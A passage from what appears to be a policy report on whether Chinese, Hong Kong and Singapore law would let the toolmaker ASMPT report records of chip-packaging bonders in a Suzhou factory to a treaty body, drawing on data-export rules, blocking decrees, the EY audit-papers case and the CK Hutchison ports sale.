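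The luxury and hotel cases involved consumer data, unlike a bonder's service history, but they show that a parent company counts as a foreign recipient. Hong Kong also counts as foreign here. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes in its translation of China's Cybersecurity Law that the Chinese phrase for "within the borders" excludes Hong Kong, Macau and Taiwan. If the Shanghai subsidiary sent personal information in its logs to a colleague in Hong Kong, it would be exporting that information.

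### What the engineer saw

The treaty body would most like to hear about the missing fourth bonder, but Article 36 may not apply to what the engineer remembers about it, because his memory is not a record. If he phoned the treaty body, he would arguably have given it no data.

China's secrecy and espionage laws do not depend on written records in the same way. The Counter-Espionage Law, as revised in 2023, covers state secrets as well as documents, data and other materials that relate to "national security and interests", a phrase it does not define. The State Secrets Law, as revised in 2024, would be relevant if the factory did military or other classified work, and the engineer might not know whether it did. The Export Control Law of 2020 restricts the information people can send abroad about controlled goods and technology, and Article 25 of the Data Security Law also puts some data under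 export control. None of these laws mentions packaging machines, but officials have wide discretion to decide what harms national security.

Under a treaty that excluded China, an engineer who told a foreign organisation about the equipment in an AI chip factory would risk prison. Interviewing him on a business trip to Singapore would not remove the risk, since he would have to go home. Under a treaty that included China, he could speak if the government allowed it, presumably with an official in the room. A treaty body should not build its system on such conversations.

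If the factory has moved the fourth bonder and stopped asking ASMPT to service it, the logs will show visits and parts for three serial numbers and nothing for the fourth. The gap could have an innocent explanation, such as the factory keeping the machine idle, but it would give inspectors something specific to ask about.

### The 2026 rule on collecting supply-chain information

On 7 April 2026 the State Council published Decree 834, which regulates the security of industrial and supply chains. In the translation attached to Zhong Lun's *China Upgrades Regulations on Industrial & Supply Chain Security*, Article 13 directs officials to act against anyone who violates Chinese laws or rules by conducting "investigations or information collection activities" about supply chains within China. At first reading, this seems to forbid a request for records of machines in China.

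Lawyers disagree about how much Article 13 adds. Zhong Lun, a large Chinese firm, reads it as an explicit ban on unauthorised supply-chain investigations, aimed at audits that foreign governments require. Dentons calls it a linking clause that refers back to existing laws on national security, state secrets, data and personal information, and prohibits nothing by itself. The wording supports Dentons, since Article 13 applies only if a person breaks some other rule.

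The American firm Debevoise is more worried about how officials will use Decree 834. Its *China's New Blocking and Supply Chain Regulations* (2026) notes that the decree does not define information collection. The firm expects the term to cover unapproved audits like those American importers commission to prove that their goods involve no forced labour, but thinks ordinary due diligence is unlikely to be banned. Foreign investigators already had reason to be careful before the decree. Debevoise recalls that in 2023 Chinese authorities raided the Mintz Group, an American investigations company, reportedly because of work on Xinjiang, and fined it about US$1.5 million under the Statistics Law.

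The distinction between ordinary business and investigation is useful for the four bonders. ASMPT's engineers have an ordinary business reason to record which machine they repaired, where and when. If ASMPT asked them to walk round the factory and count its bonders for the treaty body, they would be collecting supply-chain information for an outside purpose, and the Statistics Law, the secrecy laws and Article 13 might all apply. A reporting duty limited to records that engineers already make would be much easier to defend, though it would leave out most of what they notice.

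Chinese lawyers are also advising companies on how to refuse. Dentons suggests that a Chinese company receiving a request from a foreign head office ask whether the request rests on foreign legislation that discriminates against China, whether it goes beyond normal commercial needs and whether it involves protected data. It recommends contract terms under which a refusal on legal grounds is not a breach. The Suzhou factory could go further and write into its next purchase contract that ASMPT may not pass on service records. ASMPT's managers in Singapore can replace the head of the Shanghai subsidiary but cannot protect that person from a fine.

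### Punishing a report made in Singapore

Article 36 probably leaves ASMPT free to hand over the Singapore contract, but China could use other laws against a company for what it does abroad.

The oldest blocking law with a general scope, the Ministry of Commerce's *阻断外国法律与措施不当域外适用办法* (2021), fits the case badly. It applies when a foreign law wrongly stops Chinese parties from doing normal business with a third country. The typical example would be an American law that stops a Chinese company from trading with Iran. 廖 (2021) argues in *《阻断外国法律与措施不当域外适用办法》的属事适用范围* that the literal wording also covers some sanctions aimed at China itself, if they have the same effect on business with third countries, but that this goes beyond what the drafters intended. A duty to report four bonders does not stop anyone from buying or selling. An American ban on ASMPT's sales from Singapore to Suzhou would come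 closer to what the rules cover. The ministry issued its first blocking order, against American sanctions, only after April 2026, according to Reed Smith's *China issues regulations on countering foreign improper extraterritorial jurisdiction*.

Decree 835, which the State Council published on 13 April 2026, has a wider reach, covering foreign states that exercise what Beijing considers improper jurisdiction outside their own territory. 玉渊谭天's *特殊时刻,两部反制新规全方位保护中国海外利益*, a commentary from a state-media account, presents data security and judicial assistance as areas the decree protects. If China were not party to the treaty, Beijing would target the national law that compelled ASMPT to report.

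The Ministry of Justice, with other departments, first decides whether the foreign measure is improper. Xinhua's *Regulations on Countering Foreign Improper Extraterritorial Jurisdiction* (2026) lists the factors, which include whether the foreign country has an appropriate connection to the conduct it regulates and whether the measure harms China's security or its citizens' rights. The ministry may then announce its finding. Nobody may carry out the measure or help to do so. Officials can summon a company for a talk, tell it to change course or issue an order prohibiting specific conduct. If the company disobeys the order, they can fine it and restrict its trade, its data exports and its staff's travel.

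The connection factor favours ASMPT. Singapore would have about as close a connection as possible if it required a company run from Singapore to report on its own sales. Beijing would have a much better case for objecting if the United States demanded the same records because the bonders contained some American parts. Treaty members would therefore do well to let a company's home country send the request.

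Lawyers differ over when the prohibition starts. Debevoise reads it as applying once the ministry has identified a measure as improper. CTILS's *Legislative Restraint and Administrative Buffering* (2026), by two lawyers at Global Law Office, dates it from the public announcement and says that administrative penalties follow only if a company defies an order addressed to it. A company that obeyed the foreign measure after an announcement could still be sued by any Chinese party it harmed. On this reading, ASMPT would at least have a warning and some time to negotiate. The article also lists disclosing data and assisting overseas investigations among the acts foreign companies should assess for risk, and a report to a treaty body could well be both.

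Chinese citizens and organisations can ask the Ministry of Justice for permission to comply with a foreign measure within set limits. Debevoise infers from the wording that ASMPT's Shanghai subsidiary could apply, because it is a Chinese company, but that its foreign parent could not. Yet *中国关于不当域外管辖的规定* (郑, 应 and colleagues, 2026), a note by the law firm Han Kun for foreign banks, confirms that the prohibition also covers people outside China.

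Decree 835 also creates a "malicious entity list" of foreign organisations and individuals that promote or take part in improper measures. Those listed can have their assets frozen, be refused visas and be banned from dealing with Chinese companies. According to the CTILS article, the list will probably be used mainly for politicians, think tanks, scholars and advisers. If so, the people who design a treaty without China would be more exposed than ASMPT, although the decree does not exempt companies.

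An older law, the National People's Congress's *中华人民共和国反外国制裁法* (2021), or Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law, also allows asset freezes. It lets the government list people and organisations that take part, even indirectly, in discriminatory measures against China, and then act against them and the senior managers of listed organisations. In 2025 China's State Council, in *实施《中华人民共和国反外国制裁法》的规定*, extended this to anyone who carries out, assists or supports acts that endanger China's sovereignty, security or development interests. Under these rules, officials may freeze property including shares, intellectual property and unpaid invoices. For ASMPT, that would cover its stake in Shenzhen Leading Semiconductor Industry and whatever its Chinese customers owe it at the time.

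Decree 834 adds two more grounds. Article 14 lets the government investigate foreign countries and international organisations that harm China's supply chains by discriminatory means, so Beijing could retaliate against the treaty body. Article 15 covers foreign companies that break off normal dealings with Chinese parties or discriminate against them. CISTEC's *産業チェーン・サプライチェーン安全調査工作弁法について* (2026), a briefing by a Japanese centre for trade-control compliance, describes how follow-up measures in June 2026 let the Ministry of Commerce question the parties and investigate on site in foreign countries. An investigation at ASMPT's headquarters would presumably need Singapore's consent.

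The word "discriminatory" matters for how to write the reporting duty. Beijing could easily call the duty discriminatory if ASMPT had to report only its machines in China, but that would be harder to argue if every toolmaker had to report every TCB tool in the world, including those in Taiwan, Korea and the United States. A worldwide duty would probably not stop Beijing from retaliating if it wanted to, but it would help ASMPT explain itself to Chinese customers and make it easier for China to join the treaty later.

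Debevoise finds that Beijing has applied its earlier sanctions and lists relatively rarely, and quotes a Ministry of Commerce statement of October 2025 that it had targeted "only a very small number of foreign entities". The ministry listed PVH, the American clothing company, in February 2025 after an investigation, begun in September 2024, into its treatment of products from Xinjiang. A single report on four bonders might go unpunished, but regular reports on all of China's AI packaging under a treaty that Beijing had rejected would be a much bigger provocation.

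### What changes if China joins

Several of these laws have clauses about treaties, but none simply frees a company to report. Under Article 36, the Chinese authorities handle foreign requests for data according to the treaties China has joined. Companies still may not hand over data without the authorities' approval. Article 41 of the Personal Information Protection Law has the same structure. A treaty therefore gives the foreign side a channel to the Chinese government, which decides on the request.

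The Hague Evidence Convention, a treaty on obtaining evidence abroad for civil lawsuits, shows how such a channel works. The post on the Transnational Litigation Blog describes the steps, based on guidance from China's Ministry of Justice. A foreign court sends a written request to the ministry. After the Chinese side examines and approves it, a Chinese court collects the evidence, and the ministry sends the result back. If no treaty applies, the request goes to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

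Requesting the four bonders' logs by the same route would put the Chinese government between ASMPT's subsidiary and the treaty body. A ministry would learn which factory the treaty body suspected, and it could delay or alter the logs. The treaty body could still check them against the Singapore contract. If the contract listed four serial numbers and the logs covered only three, the treaty body would know that one machine's logs were missing. It should therefore obtain sales records directly from headquarters even after China has joined.

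A treaty could do better than the Hague model. Article 36 requires approval but not a separate one for each request, so China could agree in the treaty to approve named types of record in advance. The subsidiary would then send its logs to the treaty body and a Chinese ministry at the same time. The treaty would have to name the ministry because the Data Security Law does not say which authority enforces Article 36, as Zhou and colleagues pointed out in 2021. It would also need to settle in advance that the logs are not important data or, if they are, that their export has clearance. Otherwise a factory could ask the internet regulator to stop an export that another ministry had approved.

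The other treaty clauses are more general. Article 38 of the Personal Information Protection Law allows for treaties in its ordinary conditions for sending personal information abroad. Article 4 of Decree 835 provides that China and another state may settle overlapping claims to jurisdiction by treaty or consultation. The Ministry of Commerce's 2021 blocking rules commit the government to observe its treaties, and Article 25 of the Data Security Law mentions international obligations as one purpose of export controls on data. These clauses would make it awkward for Beijing to punish ASMPT for a report required by a treaty China had ratified. The main gap is state secrets, which Article 53 of the Data Security Law leaves to the State Secrets Law, so the treaty would have to deal with classified factories explicitly.

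### When the question itself leaks

Information also flows to Beijing, and mainland law makes this much easier than sending it out of the mainland. Under Article 35 of the Data Security Law, organisations and individuals must cooperate when the police or state security agencies need data to protect national security or investigate crimes. The agencies must first go through strict approval procedures, but these are internal to the state. A company that refuses faces a fine of RMB 50,000 to RMB 500,000.

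The National Intelligence Law of 2017 is broader. It obliges organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with state intelligence work "in accordance with law", and to keep secret what they learn about it. Lawyers have argued about how far these duties extend, most publicly over the telecoms company Huawei. Huawei's Chinese lawyers told American regulators that the law did not oblige the company to install back doors in its equipment and did not apply to its subsidiaries abroad. Donald Clarke, an American scholar of Chinese law, replied that the legal wording matters less than whether a company could refuse in practice, and he saw no reason to think it could.

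The dispute matters less for ASMPT than it did for Huawei, because nobody doubts that the law covers the Shanghai subsidiary and its staff. On the narrower reading, the law does not cover the parent in Singapore, because it is a foreign company. Chinese citizens at headquarters are a less clear case, since the duty applies to citizens and they may have family in China.

Beijing also asks foreign chip companies for information openly. In October 2025 the Ministry of Commerce sent American chipmakers questionnaires about their sales in China, including costs and profits, as part of an investigation into whether their prices were unfairly low. Bloomberg's *China Seeks Sensitive Data From US Firms in Semiconductor Probe* (2025) described the information as sensitive. If ASMPT received a similar questionnaire, it would have to weigh its duties to customers and to the treaty body against its sales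 in China.

In the case of the four bonders, the treaty body writes to ASMPT in confidence and asks about one factory in Suzhou. A compliance officer in Singapore asks the Shanghai staff for the logs. If a state security officer then asks the staff what headquarters wanted, they have to answer, and they may not be allowed to tell the compliance officer that they did. The Chinese government then knows which factory is under suspicion, and the factory may have time to bring the fourth bonder back before an inspector arrives.

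The treaty body could reduce this risk by asking only for what Singapore already holds, so that nobody has to contact Shanghai. It could also hide the real question among others. If it asked about 40 factories but suspected only one, an official who saw the list would learn little. Regular reports on every TCB tool would be best, because there would be no specific question to leak, but they are also the reports most likely to run into the rules on important data.

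The same duties could expose records from outside China. If an engineer in Shanghai can open ASMPT's worldwide service database, state security officers can require that engineer to look up the bonders in a Taiwanese or Korean factory. Other treaty members would not want Beijing to get their declarations this way. ASMPT would need to restrict mainland accounts to records of mainland machines, and inspectors would need to check that it had.

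The table applies these rules to the Suzhou request, with a separate row for logs that engineers enter directly into a Singapore database.

| Record | Treaty with China | Treaty without China |
|---|---|---|
| Sales contract in Singapore | The parent can report it directly, and the treaty body can use it to check what comes from the mainland | Article 36 does not apply, but Beijing could punish the parent under Decree 835 or the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law |
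| Service logs on a Shanghai server | They go through a Chinese ministry, or straight to the treaty body if China has approved this in advance | They need an approval that Beijing would almost certainly refuse, and the staff who sent them could be fined |
| Service logs entered directly in Singapore | The parent can report them once China has cleared any important data | Article 36 probably does not apply, but the rules on important data may, and Beijing could still punish the parent |
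| What the engineer saw | He can speak if the government allows it, though an inspector's own visit would be better evidence | The treaty body should not ask, because he could go to prison |

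## What a Hong Kong listing and Hong Kong staff expose ASMPT to

A mainland statute applies in Hong Kong only if Beijing adds it to an annex of the Basic Law, the city's constitution, as it did with the National Security Law in 2020. China's legislature considered adding the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law in August 2021, then put off the decision. The Data Security Law is not in the annex. If an ASMPT employee in Hong Kong already had a copy of the Suzhou service logs, Article 36 of that law would probably not stop the employee from sending them to a treaty body.

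Hong Kong has its own security laws, however, and its own regulators, who can demand records from ASMPT.

### Listing, subsidiaries and incorporation

ASMPT's shares are listed on the Hong Kong exchange, and it has subsidiaries with staff in the city. Its parent company is incorporated in the Cayman Islands rather than in Hong Kong, as are many other companies on the exchange.

| Tie | What Hong Kong authorities can demand | What they can forbid |
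|---|---|---|
| Share listing | Accounts, announcements to investors, and records that bear on suspected fraud or misconduct | Trading in the shares |
| Subsidiaries and staff | Documents and answers, under a court order or a search warrant | Disclosing state secrets, colluding with foreign bodies, exporting controlled goods without a licence |
| Incorporation of the parent (which ASMPT lacks) | A government inspection of the company's affairs | Security offences anywhere in the world, since the company would count as a Hong Kong body |

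The Hong Kong police could still search the offices of ASMPT's subsidiaries if the company moved its listing to Singapore. Closing the subsidiaries but keeping the listing would leave few records in the city to seize, though the securities regulator could still demand records.

Britain has some power over ASMPT because the parent company is incorporated in the Cayman Islands, a British territory to which London routinely extends its sanctions. If Britain joined the treaty, it could probably put legal duties on the parent. The parent may hold few tool records, but it can instruct the companies it owns.

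### What the securities regulator can ask for

The Securities and Futures Commission (SFC) regulates Hong Kong's financial markets. The SFC (2017) lists its functions as keeping the markets fair and orderly, protecting investors and suppressing improper practices. Its powers to demand records serve those purposes.

Section 179 of the Securities and Futures Ordinance allows the Securities and Futures Commission (SFC) to look into a listed company's affairs. *Production of Audit Working Papers to the Securities and Futures Commission* (2004), guidance for accountants from the city's accountancy institute, HKICPA, sets out when the SFC may do so. There must be signs of fraud, an unlawful purpose, oppression of shareholders, misconduct by managers or during the listing, or shareholders not getting information they could reasonably expect. The SFC may also act to help a foreign regulator.

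Once one of these conditions holds, the SFC can demand papers from the company's auditors, its bankers and others who have dealt with it. Refusing without a reasonable excuse is a crime. An auditor who tells the client about the demand also commits a crime, so the SFC could obtain papers on ASMPT from Deloitte without ASMPT knowing. Anyone who complies is immune from civil claims for doing so, and a treaty could usefully give the same protection to toolmakers whose customers threaten to sue.

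The SFC could therefore obtain the records a treaty body wants. If someone alleged that ASMPT had invented sales to a factory in Suzhou, investigators could ask for the contracts, delivery papers and service logs to check that the bonders exist. But the SFC could not open an inquiry just to count bonders, because owning one is not a sign of fraud.

The SFC also could not easily pass on what it had to a treaty body. Section 186 lets it help authorities abroad, on conditions described in the Legislative Council's *Report of the Bills Committee on Securities and Futures (Amendment) Bill 2015* (2015). The recipient must do work like the SFC's, or regulate or investigate financial services or "the affairs of corporations". It must have adequate secrecy rules, and the help must serve the public interest. The SFC also considers whether the other side would do the same for Hong Kong. It would seem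 a stretch for a treaty body to argue that counting a company's machines is investigating its affairs, since the rest of the provision is about financial and company regulators.

The 2015 bill widened the section so that the SFC could also help foreign regulators with routine supervision, but only of firms that hold an SFC licence, such as brokers, and companies in the same group. Some legislators still worried that foreign regulators would go on fishing expeditions. Because of the limit to licensed firms and their groups, Hong Kong would need a new law before it could collect tool records for a treaty. It would presumably pass one if China joined, since Beijing decides whether China's treaties extend to the city.

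### What the exchange makes ASMPT publish

The exchange's listing rules require regular accounts and announcements of large transactions. They also require a company to say how much of its sales go to its largest customers, but not to name them, so ASMPT can give only a combined share for its top five. The rules don't require a list of machines or addresses.

A separate duty in the Securities and Futures Ordinance could matter more to a treaty. Listed companies must promptly disclose inside information, meaning specific facts that would probably move the share price a lot if investors knew them. One confidential question about four bonders would not meet that test, but a warning from Beijing that Chinese customers would cancel orders because of ASMPT's reports probably would, and the board might then have to announce it. The SFC can waive the duty if disclosure would break foreign law. Treaty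 members who want their requests kept confidential should therefore require confidentiality in their own statutes, because simply asking for it might not be enough.

### The Ernst & Young case

The SFC has already gone to court over records held on the mainland. In November 2009 Standard Water applied to list its shares in Hong Kong. Ernst & Young's Hong Kong firm (EY) was its auditor and its reporting accountant, responsible for checking the figures given to investors. In March 2010 EY resigned after finding inconsistencies in the company's documents, and Standard Water soon withdrew its application. The SFC began an investigation and asked for EY's working papers. EY's mainland affiliate, Ernst & Young Hua Ming, had done part of the audit as EY's agent and held papers on the mainland.

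EY failed to comply with five formal notices, according to the SFC (2014), though the law firm Charltons counts nine in *Court Orders EY to Produce Accounting Records to SFC* (2014). The notices came under section 183, which lets the SFC question anyone it believes may have information relevant to an investigation. According to Mondaq's *PRC laws no excuse for non compliance with SFC requests*, EY said that Hua Ming was a separate legal entity whose files it had no right to see. EY also argued, partly on state secrecy grounds, that even if it could get the files, mainland law restricted sending them abroad and prohibited giving them directly to an overseas regulator.

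The SFC had also asked the mainland authority for the records, but Hua Ming did not give them to that authority either, according to Accounting Today's *Hong Kong Securities Regulator Sues Ernst & Young*. In August 2012 the SFC took EY to court.

In March 2013, just before the trial, EY found some of the documents on hard drives in its own Hong Kong office. It still refused to produce them, arguing that the drives belonged to Hua Ming.

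Mr Justice Ng ruled for the SFC on 23 May 2014. He found that EY had "deliberately withheld" information and called the state secrets objection "a complete red herring". He ordered EY to produce the records and to pay the SFC's costs on a punitive scale. The court accepted that mainland law did not completely ban producing such papers. There was a clearance procedure, and the SFC argued that EY had done nothing to follow it.

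The SFC's *Ernst & Young produces audit working papers in Hong Kong* (2014) reports that in June 2014 EY handed over a disc of files from its Hong Kong office and asked for five more weeks to search the remaining drives. EY appealed against the part of the order that covered Hua Ming's papers, and also sent those papers to the China Securities Regulatory Commission, the mainland's securities regulator, for clearance. The SFC's *EY's appeal over audit working papers discontinued* (2015) records that by July 2015 the SFC had everything it had asked for, and EY dropped the appeal.

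The most practical lesson for ASMPT comes from the hard drives: a mainland file becomes much easier to demand once a copy is in a Hong Kong office, whoever owns the disk. A Hong Kong judge may also interpret mainland law independently and expect a company to apply for clearance before citing that law as an obstacle. ASMPT would find it harder than EY did to claim that it has no access to its Shanghai records, because it owns its mainland subsidiaries outright.

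The case is weaker evidence about records that have never left the mainland. The court ordered EY to produce Hua Ming's papers, but EY first gave them to a Chinese regulator for clearance, and that regulator had a working relationship with the SFC. If China were not in the treaty, the treaty body would have no such partner. The case also predates the Data Security Law. Article 36 of that law is about foreign countries, so it may not cover the SFC, but it is less clear that a Hong Kong court acting for a treaty body would also fall outside it.

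The SFC got the complete file almost three years after the lawsuit began, and a factory could move a bonder many times in that time.

### Two national security laws

The laws most likely to stop ASMPT's Hong Kong staff from reporting are the National Security Law, which Beijing imposed in June 2020, and the Safeguarding National Security Ordinance, which Hong Kong's legislature passed in March 2024.

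The 2020 law makes it a crime to collude with a foreign country or "external elements". Under Article 29, this includes unlawfully giving state secrets, or "intelligence concerning national security", to a foreign country or to any organisation outside China. It also includes conspiring with such a body, or taking its instructions or money, to impose sanctions or carry out other hostile activities against China or Hong Kong. The normal sentence is three to ten years in prison, and grave cases can bring life imprisonment. The foreign organisation commits the same offence, so in theory a court could convict the treaty body too. Companies can be fined and lose their licence to operate.

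Under the 2024 ordinance, information is a state secret if it is secret, concerns one of seven listed subjects, and would be likely to endanger national security if disclosed without lawful authority. The subjects include defence and foreign affairs, but also the economic and social development of China or Hong Kong, and their technology. This definition is close to the mainland's. Acquiring, possessing and disclosing state secrets are separate offences. For disclosure, prosecutors generally have to show that the accused knew what the information was and either meant to endanger national security or was reckless about it.

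The ordinance also has an espionage offence, with a maximum sentence of 20 years. It covers anyone who, with intent to endanger national security, collects or passes on information useful to an "external force". That term includes international organisations, so a treaty body would count as an external force in Hong Kong, whatever its status under the mainland's Data Security Law.

Both laws apply to acts outside Hong Kong. The 2020 law covers these offences when committed anywhere in the world by permanent residents or companies formed in Hong Kong, and its Article 38 extends this to everyone else if the offence is against Hong Kong. A Singaporean manager who sends a report about Suzhou from Singapore has done nothing that obviously harms Hong Kong, though a prosecutor might argue otherwise. The 2024 ordinance covers acts abroad by Hong Kong residents and locally formed companies and, for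 some offences, by any company with a place of business in the city.

### A delivery note from Hong Kong

Suppose ASMPT's logistics company in Hong Kong shipped the four bonders to Suzhou and still has the delivery papers, which show the model, serial numbers and address. The treaty body asks for the papers, and an employee in Hong Kong emails a copy.

Officials would find it hard to call those papers a state secret, since the factory, the haulage company and the customs agents have all seen them. But officials could describe a list of every TCB tool in mainland China as a secret about Chinese technology.

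Hong Kong's Chief Executive, the head of its government, would settle that argument. Under Article 47 of the 2020 law, when such an issue arises the court must ask the Chief Executive whether the material involves state secrets, and the answer binds the court. The defence would have to be about knowledge and intent. An employee who obeyed an order from headquarters would have a good case as long as nobody had objected to the treaty, but would find it harder to deny being reckless after Beijing had publicly denounced it as a threat to China.

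Collusion is the greater worry under a treaty that China hasn't joined and that bans the sale of packaging machines to China. Beijing would probably call the ban a sanction. A prosecutor could then claim that ASMPT's staff were helping the treaty body enforce it, especially if their reports named the Chinese factories that members should stop supplying. Prosecutors would have a much weaker case if the treaty only required a count of machines. If China had joined the treaty and extended it to Hong Kong, the staff would have lawful authority for any report within its terms.

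The Hong Kong government has repeatedly reassured businesses, saying that the laws target a small minority, that prosecutors must prove intent, and that ordinary commercial activity is safe. The reassurance has some support, since prosecutors have used the laws mainly against politicians, activists and people in the media.

Critics answer that the wording is so broad that safety depends on official restraint. The American government warned companies in September 2024 that the new ordinance added to the risks of doing business in the city. Critics can also point to the newspaper Apple Daily, which closed before any trial in June 2021, within days of the police freezing about HK$18 million belonging to three companies behind it. More than four years later, a court convicted the paper's founder, Jimmy Lai, of conspiring to collude with foreign forces. Part of the case against Lai was that he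 had asked foreign governments to impose sanctions.

The two readings conflict less than they seem to. Hong Kong seems very unlikely to prosecute someone over a delivery note, but the person who sent it would risk years in prison to help an organisation abroad. Most sensible employees would refuse to send one, and a treaty body should not ask them to.

ASMPT could largely avoid the problem by keeping records of mainland machines out of Hong Kong. It may also want to move any records its Hong Kong companies hold on Taiwanese and Korean factories, because police there can search offices and computers in national security cases. This should be straightforward before a treaty exists, because Hong Kong has never brought into force the section of its privacy law that would restrict sending personal data abroad, and ordinary sales files rarely contain much else that is sensitive.

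### United Nations sanctions only

Hong Kong enforces United Nations Security Council sanctions when China's foreign ministry instructs it to. It does not enforce sanctions imposed by individual states or by groups such as the European Union. In October 2022 a superyacht linked to Alexei Mordashov, a Russian businessman under American, British and EU sanctions, anchored in Hong Kong. The Chief Executive, John Lee, declined to act against it, saying there was no legal basis to do so.

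The city's statute on United Nations sanctions covers only measures against places outside China. Hong Kong officials would therefore not help a treaty that relied on bans if China had not joined it. Even if treaty members objected to a shipment of TCB tools to the mainland, officials would not stop it or order ASMPT's Hong Kong companies to report the sale.

The policy does not stop companies from obeying foreign sanctions, and banks in Hong Kong commonly do because they need access to dollars. If Singapore told ASMPT to stop supplying TCB tools to China, the group's Hong Kong companies could comply without breaking the city's sanctions law, although the collusion offence would still make some managers nervous. These companies are already used to following rules that Hong Kong does not enforce, because Washington has treated exports to the city much like exports to the mainland since 2020.

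### The CK Hutchison ports sale

Beijing can also put pressure on a Hong Kong-listed group without using Hong Kong law. CK Hutchison, the conglomerate of the billionaire Li Ka-shing and his family, is incorporated in the Cayman Islands and listed in Hong Kong, as ASMPT is. Its headquarters are also in Hong Kong, while ASMPT's are not.

On 4 March 2025 CK Hutchison agreed to sell most of its ports business to a group led by the American investment firm BlackRock. The sale covered 43 ports in 23 countries, including two beside the Panama Canal, and valued the business at US$22.8 billion. President Trump, who had demanded an end to what he called Chinese control of the canal, praised the deal.

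Ta Kung Pao, a pro-Beijing newspaper in Hong Kong, was the first to attack the sale, calling it a betrayal of China. Beijing's two offices for Hong Kong affairs had reposted four of its commentaries by 28 March, according to RTHK's *Beijing offices again question CK Hutchison ports deal* (2025). One of the commentaries, described in Reuters' *CK Hutchison shares drop after earnings*, argued that the sale violated the 2024 security ordinance's "highest principle" of safeguarding China's sovereignty, security and development interests. That principle is a general statement at the start of the ordinance, and breaching it is not an offence. Hong Kong's authorities brought no case over the sale. Still, the commentary shows how easily the pro-Beijing press can turn a business decision about ports on other continents into a national security matter.

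More serious pressure came from the mainland. Bloomberg reported that Chinese authorities had told state-owned firms to hold off on new deals with the Li family's businesses (Jim, Chatterjee and Barbuscia, *CK Hutchison will not sign deal to sell strategic Panama ports*). On 28 March China's market regulator announced an antitrust review of the port sale, and CK Hutchison let the planned signing date of 2 April pass. A month later the regulator warned the parties not to get round the review "by any means" (Cheng, 2025, *Regulator monitoring CK Hutchison's planned port asset sales*).

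CK Hutchison then invited Chinese state-owned companies to join the buyers. The shipping group Cosco wanted a large stake, but the other buyers wanted it to have a small one, according to gCaptain's *CK Hutchison takes Panama to arbitration as canal port fight drags on*. In January 2026 CK Hutchison considered dividing the ports into parcels so that Cosco could have more of those in regions friendlier to China, such as Africa, according to Bloomberg's *Li Ka-shing Mulls New Ownership Terms to Complete Ports Deal* (2026), which cites people familiar with the plan.

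Then, at the end of January, Panama's highest court struck down CK Hutchison's contract for the two canal ports, and in February the government took them over. CK Hutchison's *Unaudited Results for the Six Months Ended 30 June 2026* (2026) describe this as a forced termination. The group is claiming more than US$1.5 billion from Panama under an investment treaty, and its local subsidiary is claiming at least US$2 billion in a separate case. But the two ports made up only about 4% of the value of the sale, so their loss does not explain why the rest is stuck. In August 2026, 17 months after the sale was announced, the finance director said there was "absolutely nothing to report", according to Maritime Logistics Professional's *CK Hutchison Earnings Hit by Halted Panama Port Operations* (2026). Zhao (2026), in *CK Hutchison Seeks $1.5 Billion for Loss of Panama Assets*, reports that the buyers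 now include Cosco and another state company, China Merchants, and that everyone is waiting for clearer political signals.

So Beijing has held up CK Hutchison's sale of dozens of ports outside China. The company's Hong Kong listing and Cayman incorporation seem to have made little difference. China's antitrust law covers foreign deals that affect competition in the Chinese market, wherever the seller is incorporated. The family and the group also have a great deal to lose in China. CK Hutchison's ports in Shanghai and at Yantian, in Shenzhen, were among the strongest performers in its ports division in the first half of 2026.

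The episode has not ruined CK Hutchison. Earnings in its ports division rose 4% in the first half of 2026 despite the loss of its Panama ports, and its shares had gained 32% in the year to 20 August. But the company avoided an open fight with Beijing and offered Chinese state firms a share of the deal, so its results are weak evidence of how Beijing treats a company that defies it.

### Why ASMPT's shareholders are harder to press

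ASMPT has no equivalent of the Li family, a controlling owner in Hong Kong with whom Beijing could settle matters. Its largest shareholder, ASM International, is a Dutch company that does not control it and would not be embarrassed by a Ta Kung Pao editorial about betraying the motherland.

ASM International sells its own machines to Chinese chipmakers, so Beijing could threaten those sales in the hope that the company's two directors on ASMPT's board would argue for caution. The Dutch government could press ASM International the other way. The American and other fund managers with large stakes would be less useful to either side. They hold ASMPT on behalf of clients and can sell if the risk rises, and BlackRock's experience with the ports is unlikely to encourage them to challenge Beijing over bonders. A falling share price would probably influence ASMPT's managers more than anything these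 shareholders told them.

If ASMPT sells its circuit-board equipment business, the buyer will probably need clearance from China's antitrust regulator, because many Chinese electric car makers and electronics factories use the machines. Delay alone can end such a deal. The American toolmaker Applied Materials gave up its purchase of Japan's Kokusai Electric in 2021 after Chinese approval didn't arrive. ASMPT's board might be reluctant to start sending reports on Chinese factories while it is trying to complete a sale worth billions.

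A merger review could not block ASMPT's reports. Buyers will wait for clearance before they pay for a port, but ASMPT could send its tool records in minutes and could not take them back. To stop the reports, Beijing would have to deter the company beforehand, and threatening its sales in China would do that better than anything Beijing could do in Hong Kong.

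## Singapore's headquarters role and the export rules ASMPT already follows

Singapore's government is best placed to order ASMPT to report. The group's managers and general counsel work in Singapore, which, according to ASMPT, also leads its research on advanced packaging. Singapore would probably not want to act alone, because China is its largest trading partner. A treaty signed by many states would give it some political cover.

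### What Singapore's export law covers

The Strategic Goods (Control) Act, in force since 2003, requires exporters to get a permit from Singapore Customs before they send listed goods or technology abroad. It also covers some goods that only pass through the port, and some deals that people in Singapore arrange between other countries. An applicant must name the buyer and the end user, describe the intended use and keep the documents for five years.

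The maximum penalty for a first offence is two years in prison and a fine of S$100,000 or three times the value of the goods, whichever is greater. If the four bonders in the Suzhou example cost US$2 million each, the illustrative price used earlier, the fine could reach US$24 million, far above the largest fine under Article 36 of China's Data Security Law.

TCB tools do not appear to be on Singapore's export control list. Singapore does not belong to the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 states that agree on export lists for arms and for goods with both civilian and military uses, but its list closely follows the group's. The chipmaking entries mostly cover machines that print patterns on wafers, etch them or deposit material on them. A catch-all clause covers unlisted goods only if they could contribute to nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or the missiles that carry them.

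The government could add TCB tools by amending the list, without a new act. Such changes can happen quickly, as when Malaysia began requiring permits for exports of American AI chips in July 2025. Every shipment of TCB tools from Singapore would then leave an official record of the buyer, the address and the date.

Permits would still not cover service visits or machines already in China, and they might not cover a machine shipped directly from ASMPT's Malaysian factory to Suzhou. To get a record of the whole installed base, Singapore would need a statute requiring companies run from its territory to declare their machines wherever they are.

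Singapore does not normally enforce export bans that other countries impose on their own, but it does prosecute people who lie to suppliers. In February 2025 prosecutors charged three men with fraud for allegedly misleading server makers about who would end up with the servers. A customer who gave ASMPT a false delivery address for a bonder might face the same charge, if Singapore could arrest the customer.

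### Tax incentives that run to 2030 and 2031

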